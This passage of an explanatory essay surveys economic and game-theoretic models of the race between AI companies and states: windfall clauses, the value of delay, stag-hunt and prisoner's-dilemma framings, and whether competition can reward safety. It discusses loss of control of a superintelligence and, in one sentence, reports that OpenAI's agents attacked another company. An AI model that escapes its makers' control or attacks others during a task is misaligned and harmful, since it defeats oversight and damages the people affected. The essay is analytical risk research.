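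O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to help workers who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen ethical norms. They did not propose the clause to slow a race between companies, though they thought spreading the money across borders could reduce international rivalry over AI's benefits. They also wanted any company that signed to stay competitive with those that didn't, and always to have a reason to earn more. These features would make the clause easier to sign, but they also preserve much of the reward for winning. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion gives away about $488 billion and keeps more than 90 percent.

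Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, put the idea into the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. The number *e*<sub>wc</sub> measures how little the companies value those causes. At 0 they value the donation as much as winning the money themselves, and at 1 it is worth nothing to them. The clause multiplies the enmity between companies by

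(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*e*<sub>wc</sub>).

If the winner gives away half the prize and *e*<sub>wc</sub> is 0.5, this factor is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. For two companies that know each other's capabilities, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the clause lowers the risk of disaster from the 42 percent in the earlier table to 30 percent. Signing would raise each company's expected payoff from 0.29 to 0.35, because the lower risk is worth more to it than the money it might give away.

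The effect depends heavily on the size of the pledge. In the $5 trillion example, the company gives away just under 10 percent of its profit. In the same calculation as before, a pledge of that fraction lowers the risk only from 42 to 40 percent, while a full pledge would remove the risk and raise each company's expected payoff to 0.5. Bova and colleagues think companies might pledge the whole windfall while it still seems a remote possibility.

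If the companies don't care about the good causes, the factor is 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize, and the clause doesn't improve safety. The donation reduces the value of winning and the value of a rival's safe victory by the same proportion, so a company is as willing as before to risk disaster to win. In the standard contest, however, a smaller prize always reduces effort, because effort costs money whatever the prize is worth.

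Bova and colleagues make the clause binding only if every competitor has signed, which avoids the dilemma about pledging alone. They also find that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. But these results assume that the winner pays, and a company with extremely powerful AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues reply that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but that doesn't mean they will find one. The results also assume that the prize can be divided, which fits profits better than military superiority.

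### The value of a month

None of these models estimates how much time a rule might gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to do so for a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company in the model divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research to make its AI models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, the company chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed throughout the period, and the rest serves customers.

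In the model, if the companies put half their computing power into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter adds only about four months. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that goes slower has more of it for the later stages.

Using a powerful model adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds some with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A month of delay therefore exposes the world to existing models for longer, but people know more about safety when the most dangerous models arrive.

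Gan calls the net benefit the *value of a month*, or *V*, which no longer stands for a prize here. If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. A value of 1 percent means that one more month of delay lowers *H* by 0.01. At full speed, *H* is about 1.39, which gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and the value of a month is 8.3 percent. One more month of delay for everyone would therefore lower the probability to about 73 percent.

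Each of *N* companies tries to maximise

e<sup>−*H̄*</sup> × e<sup>−*rT*</sup> × (*Πp* + *B*).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where *H̄* is the average hazard across the companies' chosen speeds. The second factor reduces the value of money that arrives later, where *T* is the company's arrival date and *r* is the monthly discount rate. In the last factor, *B* is what a surviving company is worth without the prize, *Π* is the prize, and *p* is the company's chance of winning it.

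That chance depends on how many months separate the companies, not on their shares of total effort. A parameter κ measures how much a head start raises it. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, which gives a company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

### Why a racing company waits for less time

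If a rule sets one speed for everyone, all the companies arrive together. Another month of delay reduces what they stand to gain by *r*, or 0.25 percent, and doesn't change any company's chance of winning the prize. The companies as a group therefore benefit from more delay as long as a month is worth more than 0.25 percent. Gan calls this threshold the *hurdle*.

A company that chooses its speed alone has a much higher hurdle. Suppose that there are three companies and that the prize makes up half of everything at stake, a share that Gan writes as π. A company that arrives a month before it otherwise would gains 0.25 percent from the earlier date. It also improves its chance of winning, which adds κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or 2.5 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent. On the other side, it counts only its own loss from the added danger, which is a third of the loss to all three companies. It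 therefore keeps speeding up until the value of a month reaches three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. For any number of companies, the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

In this example, discounting adds 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle, the hazard externality adds 0.5, and the contest adds 7.5. Gan calculates what companies would do with and without the externality, and with and without the contest. The duration in the second row below follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

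| Situation | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with each company counting all the hazard it creates | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, with no prize for speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

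The common rule achieves the most but does not remove the pressure to race. At the speed it sets, a company that secretly arrived a month earlier would still gain about 2.7 percent of its expected value. If that value were $1 trillion, the expected penalty would have to be about $27 billion for each month gained to remove the incentive to arrive early. A company that adopted the slow speed alone would achieve much less than a rule for everyone and would give up some of its own chance at the prize.

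Taking away the reward for speed lowers the pressure to race, and taking away only part of it can also help. Sharing half the prize equally in advance would reduce π from 50 to 25 percent. At that value, Gan finds that companies cut capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. The standard contest also predicts a slowdown from sharing half the prize, but in Gan's model a change in the prize affects research more because the value of a month changes slowly as companies cut back.

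The contest's share of the danger from racing depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction under the common rule. If each company first has to count all the hazard it creates, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize after that accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

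The two causes multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. A law that made companies pay for the danger they create would therefore weaken the effect of the contest even if the prize stayed the same. Such a law would still face the problem Askell and colleagues describe, because courts cannot collect full damages for a catastrophe that destroys the company.

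### What the calculation assumes

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Gan, an economist, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output. Gan calls the 18 months and the 75 percent illustrative. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements of what any company is doing.

Several simplifications probably make a slowdown look more attractive to companies than it would be. A company in the model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot speed up when it sees a rival gaining. It also earns nothing from customers during that period. A real company that cut capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power would have to explain to investors why it was selling nearly the same model year after year. The common rule also maximises the companies' joint payoff,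 so it leaves out the public's losses from waiting for better AI and from a catastrophe.

Delay also helps only because safety knowledge keeps growing. Without that growth, a slower takeoff only adds months of exposure to dangerous models, and Gan finds that companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. Someone who thinks safety researchers can learn little until stronger models exist should therefore expect much less from this kind of rule.

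The strength of the contest is the least certain input. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the κ that makes this their best choice, rather than measuring how much the AI market rewards a head start. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent hurdle at that speed, and choosing κ this way attributes the rest to the contest. If companies actually go fast because their leaders underestimate the danger, Gan would be attributing the effect of their optimism to competition.

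The answer changes when Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent. The value of a month at that speed falls to 1.7 percent, and a much weaker contest is enough to explain why companies race. Removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, and removing it second closes 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality accounts for more of the danger than the contest does.

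If the probability is below about 12 percent, the assumed contest disappears. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the figure to use in the model. At 10 percent, the value of a month at full speed is 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that companies face without any prize for speed. Companies would therefore put more than half their computing power into capability research even if arriving first earned them nothing extra.

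## The view that AI development is not a race of the assumed kind

Gan's model is one in which Gan assumes that a company gains by arriving first. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about where their field is heading, doubts that. She wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side can always get ahead and win in a classic arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the competitors to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might, and he thinks he would sprint more carefully.

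If the ice breaks, the sprinter falls in with everyone else, so sprinting may be a mistake even if he cares only about himself. He sprints largely because of what he expects Bob to do. If AI development is like this, much of the pressure to race comes from beliefs about rivals and could ease if those beliefs changed. We can't tell whether it is like this just from seeing that companies are hurrying.

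People who doubt that AI development is the kind of race usually assumed tend to conflate two claims. One is that AI has no finish line, so a lead is worth less than it seems. The other is that even the winner may end up worse off. Either could be true without the other, and they affect the pressure to race differently.

### No finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, contrast AI with the space race, which had an obvious end when somebody planted a flag on the Moon. Competition in military AI has no similar end, and each side keeps adding capabilities. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who talk about winning should say so if they mean one of these.

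They also argue that a leader's speed helps its followers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it built the model, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. If rivals get half of every gain in this way, a company that speeds up by a month ends up only two weeks further ahead.

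Both arguments imply that the prize is smaller than assumed, which reduces the pressure to race but does not remove it. In the standard contest model, cutting the prize from 100 to 20 cuts the effort of two equal competitors from 25 each to 5 each. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, much as it would be in any other industry. A competitor does better by going slower only if there is some other factor, such as a shared hazard.

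They also allow for one exception, a self-improving AI system that might turn a small lead into one nobody could close. They doubt this will happen, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would hold the leader back. Aschenbrenner argues for racing because he expects that it will happen.

### A finish line that is dangerous to cross

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and they assume that governments know this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

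Like Aschenbrenner, they expect a rival that has fallen behind to consider attacking the leader's data centres, because it would fear losing its nuclear deterrent. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because a rival whose spies succeed keeps pace and one whose spies fail has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

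A state that avoided war could still lose control of what it built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that made it. If progress were fast enough to leave every rival behind, the state would have little time to work out how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people in one company or agency the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

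Katzke and Futerman's argument complements Arbel and Tokson's. If AI advances gradually, rivals keep up and the prize is modest, whereas a sudden advance makes both the prize and the danger enormous. This is a problem for people who want to race, but it doesn't refute them. A lead could be well worth having without being decisive, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They give good reasons to think that the prize and the danger grow together, but they don't show that the danger is larger.

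In one example from proponents of this view, a state races anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, because that seems less risky. But the 20 percent is a belief about China, and if inspections lowered it below 10 percent, the United States would hold back out of pure self-interest.

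Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoff table, read the way their text requires, gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back.

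They add that their analysis still holds if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. The game would still be a stag hunt, but the race would be much harder to escape. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, each state would have to be 91 percent sure that the other would show restraint before doing so itself.

### How much danger is enough

An August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out how dangerous AI has to be before the game changes. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* the harm from losing control of it, and *q* the chance that the winner does lose control. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A side that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is less than 0 when

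*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that a treaty would make sense only if the risk were "well north of 50%". Ash wrote that a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve and retaliate if attacked, but a country that hasn't built superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with. The essay answers that the harm of losing to a rival doesn't appear in the formula, so this harm can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

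That is correct, but Ash's worry still matters because it affects how much trust a side needs. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of losing control is exactly 10 percent, a side must be certain that its rival will hold back for restraint to be as good as building. At a 20 percent risk, the required chance that the rival will hold back is 44 percent if losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and 62 percent if losing is three times as bad.

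The answer also depends on whose interests are considered. One reader of the essay observed that superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which would make *W* very large. Grace notes that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the companies' researchers and investors may care a great deal. So a gamble that is foolish for a country could still appeal to the people running a company.

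### The Rand condition

In the essay, a side that builds alone is sure to win. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the Rand Corporation drop that assumption in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline speed and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The country that builds it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of building it. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

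Against a rival at baseline speed, a country that speeds up raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*, so racing is the better reply when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows what one country can expect above and below that threshold.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
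|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 70 | 50 |
| It holds back alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |

With *c* at 10, racing alone beats mutual restraint by 10 points, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 30, racing alone is 10 points worse than mutual restraint, and the game is a stag hunt. At either value, a country whose rival is racing gains 20 points by racing too, because it loses *c* points whether or not it races. Racing therefore remains the best reply to racing above the line, though it is no longer the best reply to restraint.

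As in the earlier tables, this last result depends on a second racer adding no danger. Suppose instead that each racer adds a cost of 25. Two racers then get 10 each, a country that holds back alone gets 15 and one that races alone gets 55. Each country now does better by holding back whatever the other does, so the trap disappears. Abraham and colleagues mention that the result could change if two racers are more dangerous than one, and Grace lists the same question among the things that could change the game. A comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* by its author adds that restraint can become the only equilibrium if even the loser's AI could cause the disaster. Whether two careless developers are much more dangerous than one may therefore matter as much as how dangerous one is.

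Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI. Suppose *c* is 10, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and neither country gets anything before then. Each holds back until it sees the other race, and after that both race. A country that races first gets 70 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it arrives later, which averages 52. Holding back is worth 60, so restraint can last even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing first is worth more once the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is above 50 percent. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's case, since restraint is hardest to keep up when both sides think AGI is near.

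Another Rand researcher, Root (2026), considers sabotage as well as speed in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make this worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, although it can help in the model of Abraham and colleagues, so repetition can't be counted on to produce restraint. Root finds that cooperation might become possible once he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

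### Two companies that watch each other

Companies can change their speed over time, and they see some of what their rivals are doing. The model by Fudenberg and Koh described earlier allows for both. Each company's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and safety research advances at a speed *g* between the two. The *hazard* is the risk of disaster per unit of time once the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research.

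A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. In the simplest case, both companies start level with safety, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they move at speed *g* and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to their profit growth but exposes them to the hazard.

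If *g* is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, all as yearly rates, racing together adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth. Both companies therefore prefer joint pacing once the hazard exceeds 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster each year.

A leader loses more by slowing down alone. If it drops from full speed to *g* while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 15 percentage points, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit as before. It will do this voluntarily only if the hazard is above 0.15. These two borders separate the model's three regions.

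| Hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| Between the borders | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, both companies prefer joint pacing to joint racing, which is enough to make pacing an equilibrium. If one company breaks away, its rival soon races too, so each is choosing between joint pacing and joint racing. The same preference was not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where each company chose once without seeing the other's choice. At a hazard of 0.1, and with future profits discounted at 20 percent a year, joint pacing is worth 6.7 times current annual profit and joint racing is worth 5 times. A company has more to gain by breaking away if it can hide its progress.

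But if the companies are already racing, preferring pacing isn't enough to make them switch, because racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where a leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival never stops racing, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep a company from slowing down if it expects its rival to keep racing.

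### What moves the borders

Faster safety research lowers both borders. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower border falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the upper one from 0.15 to 0.06. At a hazard of 0.1, where either outcome was possible before, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Companies that keep pace with safety research now move nearly as fast as they could by racing, so they give up less by not racing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the gap between AI and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can.

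A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows with the gap, because patient companies give more weight to dangers that would arise late in a race.

Softer competition can have the opposite effect. If β falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so that each company's progress hurts the other less, the lower border rises from 0.05 to 0.1 while the upper one stays at 0.15. The companies now gain more by advancing together, so the danger must be greater before they prefer pacing.

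All of this assumes that AI starts level with safety. If AI is already ahead, the companies first have to pause and wait while the danger continues. In the example with a hazard of 0.1, two equally advanced companies would pause only if safety research could catch up within about 2.3 years; otherwise they would keep racing. The further AI is ahead of safety, the less likely the companies are to pause, even if they would have been willing to pace from the beginning.

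### Whether changing beliefs is enough

One objection is that calling the race something else doesn't change what anyone gains from it. Talk of a race helps to create one, according to Arbel and Tokson and the critique of Aschenbrenner mentioned earlier. But if that is right, the race is real once it has begun. A company that decides it isn't in a race will still fall behind a rival that thinks it is, and in most of the cases above the company would have done better to keep up.

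There is a good reply to this in the middle region. At a hazard of 0.1, the same companies with the same prize and rules can either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. A credible promise, or a first slowdown that the rival matches, could move them from racing to pacing without any new penalty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

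Some company leaders talk as if they were in this region. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. One would expect players in a stag hunt to answer this way, but a company planning to race might do the same, since it would gain if its rivals slowed down.

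*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where the exchange appears, examines how much trust companies need to stop racing. In its model, a company that stops can't start again, and each suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. Suppose each company would always rather stop if its rival did. When trust is low, every equilibrium still ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the companies may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. When it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. A little reassurance may therefore achieve nothing if trust stays low.

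Competitors also have to agree about the danger, and trust can't make up for disagreement. Suppose that in the one-off Rand game one country believes *c* is 10, the other believes it is 30, and each knows what the other believes. The less worried country races whatever it expects its rival to do. The more worried one would prefer mutual restraint but knows it won't get it, so it races too. To stop the race by changing beliefs, someone would have to persuade the least worried competitor.

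## The view that competition can reward safety

A company that sees no danger in AI may still adopt a safety practice if it keeps losing recruits or customers to a rival that has it. Some people therefore think there is no need to end the competition between AI companies or to convince the least worried of them that AI is dangerous. In the words of Amodei's September 2026 essay, the aim is to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

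### The race to the top

Amodei (2023) called this a "race to the top" in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In November 2026 he explained that he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy and analyses of risk that help outsiders oversee the industry. Its practices also attract talented people whom its rivals also want.

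Amodei tries to strengthen this last effect. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, quotes him describing this at a 2024 conference. He said that recruits write up their reasons for choosing Anthropic, and that after five such documents the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has "a team that's doing the same thing". Amodei now says rivals become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

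In principle, this could solve the prisoner's dilemma from the start without government help. Suppose that whenever one company races and the other holds back, the careful company attracts enough recruits and customers to take 2.5 points from the racer. The lone racer then gets 2.5 instead of 5, and the careful company gets 2.5 instead of 0. Against a careful rival, holding back now earns 3 and racing earns 2.5, while against a racing rival, holding back earns 2.5 and racing earns 1, so both companies hold back. If only half a point moves, both still race. A shift of between 1 and 2 points produces the game of Chicken.

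When both companies race, recruits have no careful company to join. One company has to be careful first, and Amodei wants it to be Anthropic.

### Which practices spread

In the quickest recent case of copying, Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied within days that "we will do the same" (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). Recruits can hardly have changed OpenAI's policy that fast. Anthropic's public example seems a more likely cause, at a time when OpenAI's own agents had just attacked another company. The practice also weakened as it spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reported in December that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

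In older cases, it is harder to tell whether other companies took safety practices from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach warns in *Two Anthropics* that large companies under similar regulatory pressure may have arrived at similar documents independently. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had done early work on red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its faults), which featured prominently in the promises seven leading companies had just made. That doesn't establish whether the other companies got the practice from Anthropic.

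Some safety practices have cost Anthropic business. Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, listed nine actions that he said undermined Anthropic's safety commitments. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, describes Amodei's reply, which listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but waited until June to release them generally, while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up much of a several-month lead. He also said that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use the strictness as a selling point against the company.

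Amodei's list is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but it counts against the idea that the market rewards safety. If safety attracted enough customers, these decisions wouldn't have been sacrifices. At least some buyers of AI for biology evidently prefer the less cautious product.

The evidence from investors is less clear. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning its latest training delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

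### Firms that build on someone else's model

Suppose several travel agencies build customer chatbots on the same company's language model, and the chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much the model's provider and the competing firms that build on it would spend on safety in such a market. Accidents cost the firms money, through lost reputation or penalties, but cost the provider nothing directly. Extra safety training by the provider helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

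Take the case in which doubling the safety training behind a product halves its accidents. If *s* is the amount of training, accidents cost the firm *b*/*s* for each unit it sells. Let *A* be the profit a firm gains when its cost per unit falls by one, and λ the price of a unit of training. The firm keeps adding training until another unit saves only as much as it costs, which happens when *Ab*/*s*² = λ. It therefore chooses

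*s* = √(*Ab*/λ).

Competition matters because a firm gains partly at its rivals' expense. When one firm's costs fall, it sells more and pushes down the prices its rivals can charge. For five firms with products halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that for every $3.50 one firm gains from lower costs, the other four together lose $2. Firms maximising the industry's profit would count only the remaining $1.50, but each competing firm counts the whole $3.50, so it chooses √(3.5/1.5) times as much safety training, or about 53 percent more.

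The wish to beat rivals makes Gan's companies go too fast but makes the firms in Tsoy's market safer. However, more competition does not always mean more safety. In this example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's safety training by 17 percent, because each firm sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. The five firms also spend about 3 percent too little on safety training when we count both industry profit and what customers gain from the products, even before we include the harm that accidents do to customers.

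The provider decides how much to spend on safety before it negotiates a fee with each firm separately. If it can get half of what the model is worth to each firm, it pays the full cost of additional safety training but receives half of the benefit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they can't arrange that when each negotiates separately.

Tsoy says only that the provider "may" invest too little, because competition also pushes it to invest more. Firms that want to beat each other value safety more, and the provider can charge for that added value. If the five firms leave all the safety work to the provider and pay by subscription, it invests too little to maximize the industry's profit only if it gets less than 43 percent of what they gain.

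Tsoy also examines what a regulator could do, assuming perfect enforcement.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | Rises if the minimum is above what firms already choose | Firms may stop using the model if the minimum is too strict |
| Minimum safety investment by the provider | Rises only once the provider does more than the firms would have chosen in total | The provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict |
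| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Profits fall, which may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Rises if they go to the firms while these still do some of the work, and otherwise to the provider | The public pays |

A moderate minimum requirement for the provider can be worthwhile even when it leaves safety unchanged. As the provider does more, the firms cut back their own training, so the provider does once what five firms would each have paid for.

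The model supports the fairly narrow claim that firms which lose money through accidents will compete to prevent them. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one provider, so it includes no rivalry like that between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Harms that markets punish

Competition can reward safety only if the people choosing between companies can tell which one is safer and have a reason to care. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that this will vary with the buyer. Governments and businesses tend to be more averse to risk. Consumers often know much less about a product than its maker does, and some of the risk may fall on other people. When a company uses its own AI internally, there is no buyer, and outsiders may not know what the company is doing.

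Competition can reward safety when the buyer bears the losses from a supplier's mistakes. Suppose a bank can choose between a careless AI supplier and a careful one that charges $2 million a year more. If the careless supplier's mistakes would cost the bank $10 million a year, the bank pays for the careful one, and the careless supplier loses a customer. But even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for protection against harms that fall on other people.

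Now suppose the careless supplier's product works perfectly, but its way of developing AI creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost the bank $10 billion. The bank's expected loss is again $10 million a year, but changing supplier barely reduces it, because the disaster would hit the bank whichever supplier it used. If losing one customer reduced the risk by a thousandth, the bank would be spending $2 million to save $10,000 a year. The bank therefore stays with the careless supplier, as does every other customer who reasons the same way.

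Insurance has a similar limit. Insurers can charge a careless company more for accidents they would have to pay for, but they have no reason to charge for damage that no policy covers.

Recruits might do more than customers to reward safety. An engineer may refuse to work for a reckless company out of conscience, even though refusing does little for the engineer's own safety. Competition for recruits could therefore push companies to address dangers that buyers ignore, provided that recruits know about those dangers and care enough. It is hard to tell from what recruits say how much they care. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that rivals overestimate the practice's importance as a result. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Money also makes recruits' motives harder to judge. Fore reports that the average Anthropic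 employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when the company went public.

Amodei himself doesn't think competition is enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted on Glenn Lockwood's website, he writes that the commercial race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting outside human control, and adds, "I believe the only solution is legislation". Anthropic likewise writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that making companies publish their safety practices is no longer enough.

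Rules can also help competition reward safety. CNAS recommends more disclosure, clearer liability for harm, support for AI insurance, and government purchasing that favours safe products. Disclosure helps buyers see which company is safer, and liability makes a company pay for some of the harm its customers would otherwise ignore. These measures work best for accidents a company could survive and pay for.

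### The cost of staying in front

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic builds ever more capable AI so that it can lead on safety, which encourages its rivals to build more capable AI as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the practices that spread will not be enough to deal with the danger that faster development brings sooner.

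Amodei accepts part of this, writing that being ahead "accelerates the field" and calling the tension real. But he argues that a company cannot set standards for an industry from far behind. Competitors have little reason to copy a company that nobody wants to work for or buy from, and they can dismiss its safety measures as practical only for a company with weak models.

Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point because it means Anthropic could stay close behind the leader and still influence the others. Dubach goes further and argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. That seems doubtful, because a rival losing recruits and customers to Anthropic has more reason to find out why.

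In Gan's illustrative figures for development at full speed, losing a month adds about 0.083 to a total hazard of 1.39. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier speeds everyone up by one month, the practices others copy from it must cut the hazard by about 6 percent to make up for that. A three-month speedup would require a cut of 15 percent or more.

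## How much being first is worth and how long a lead lasts

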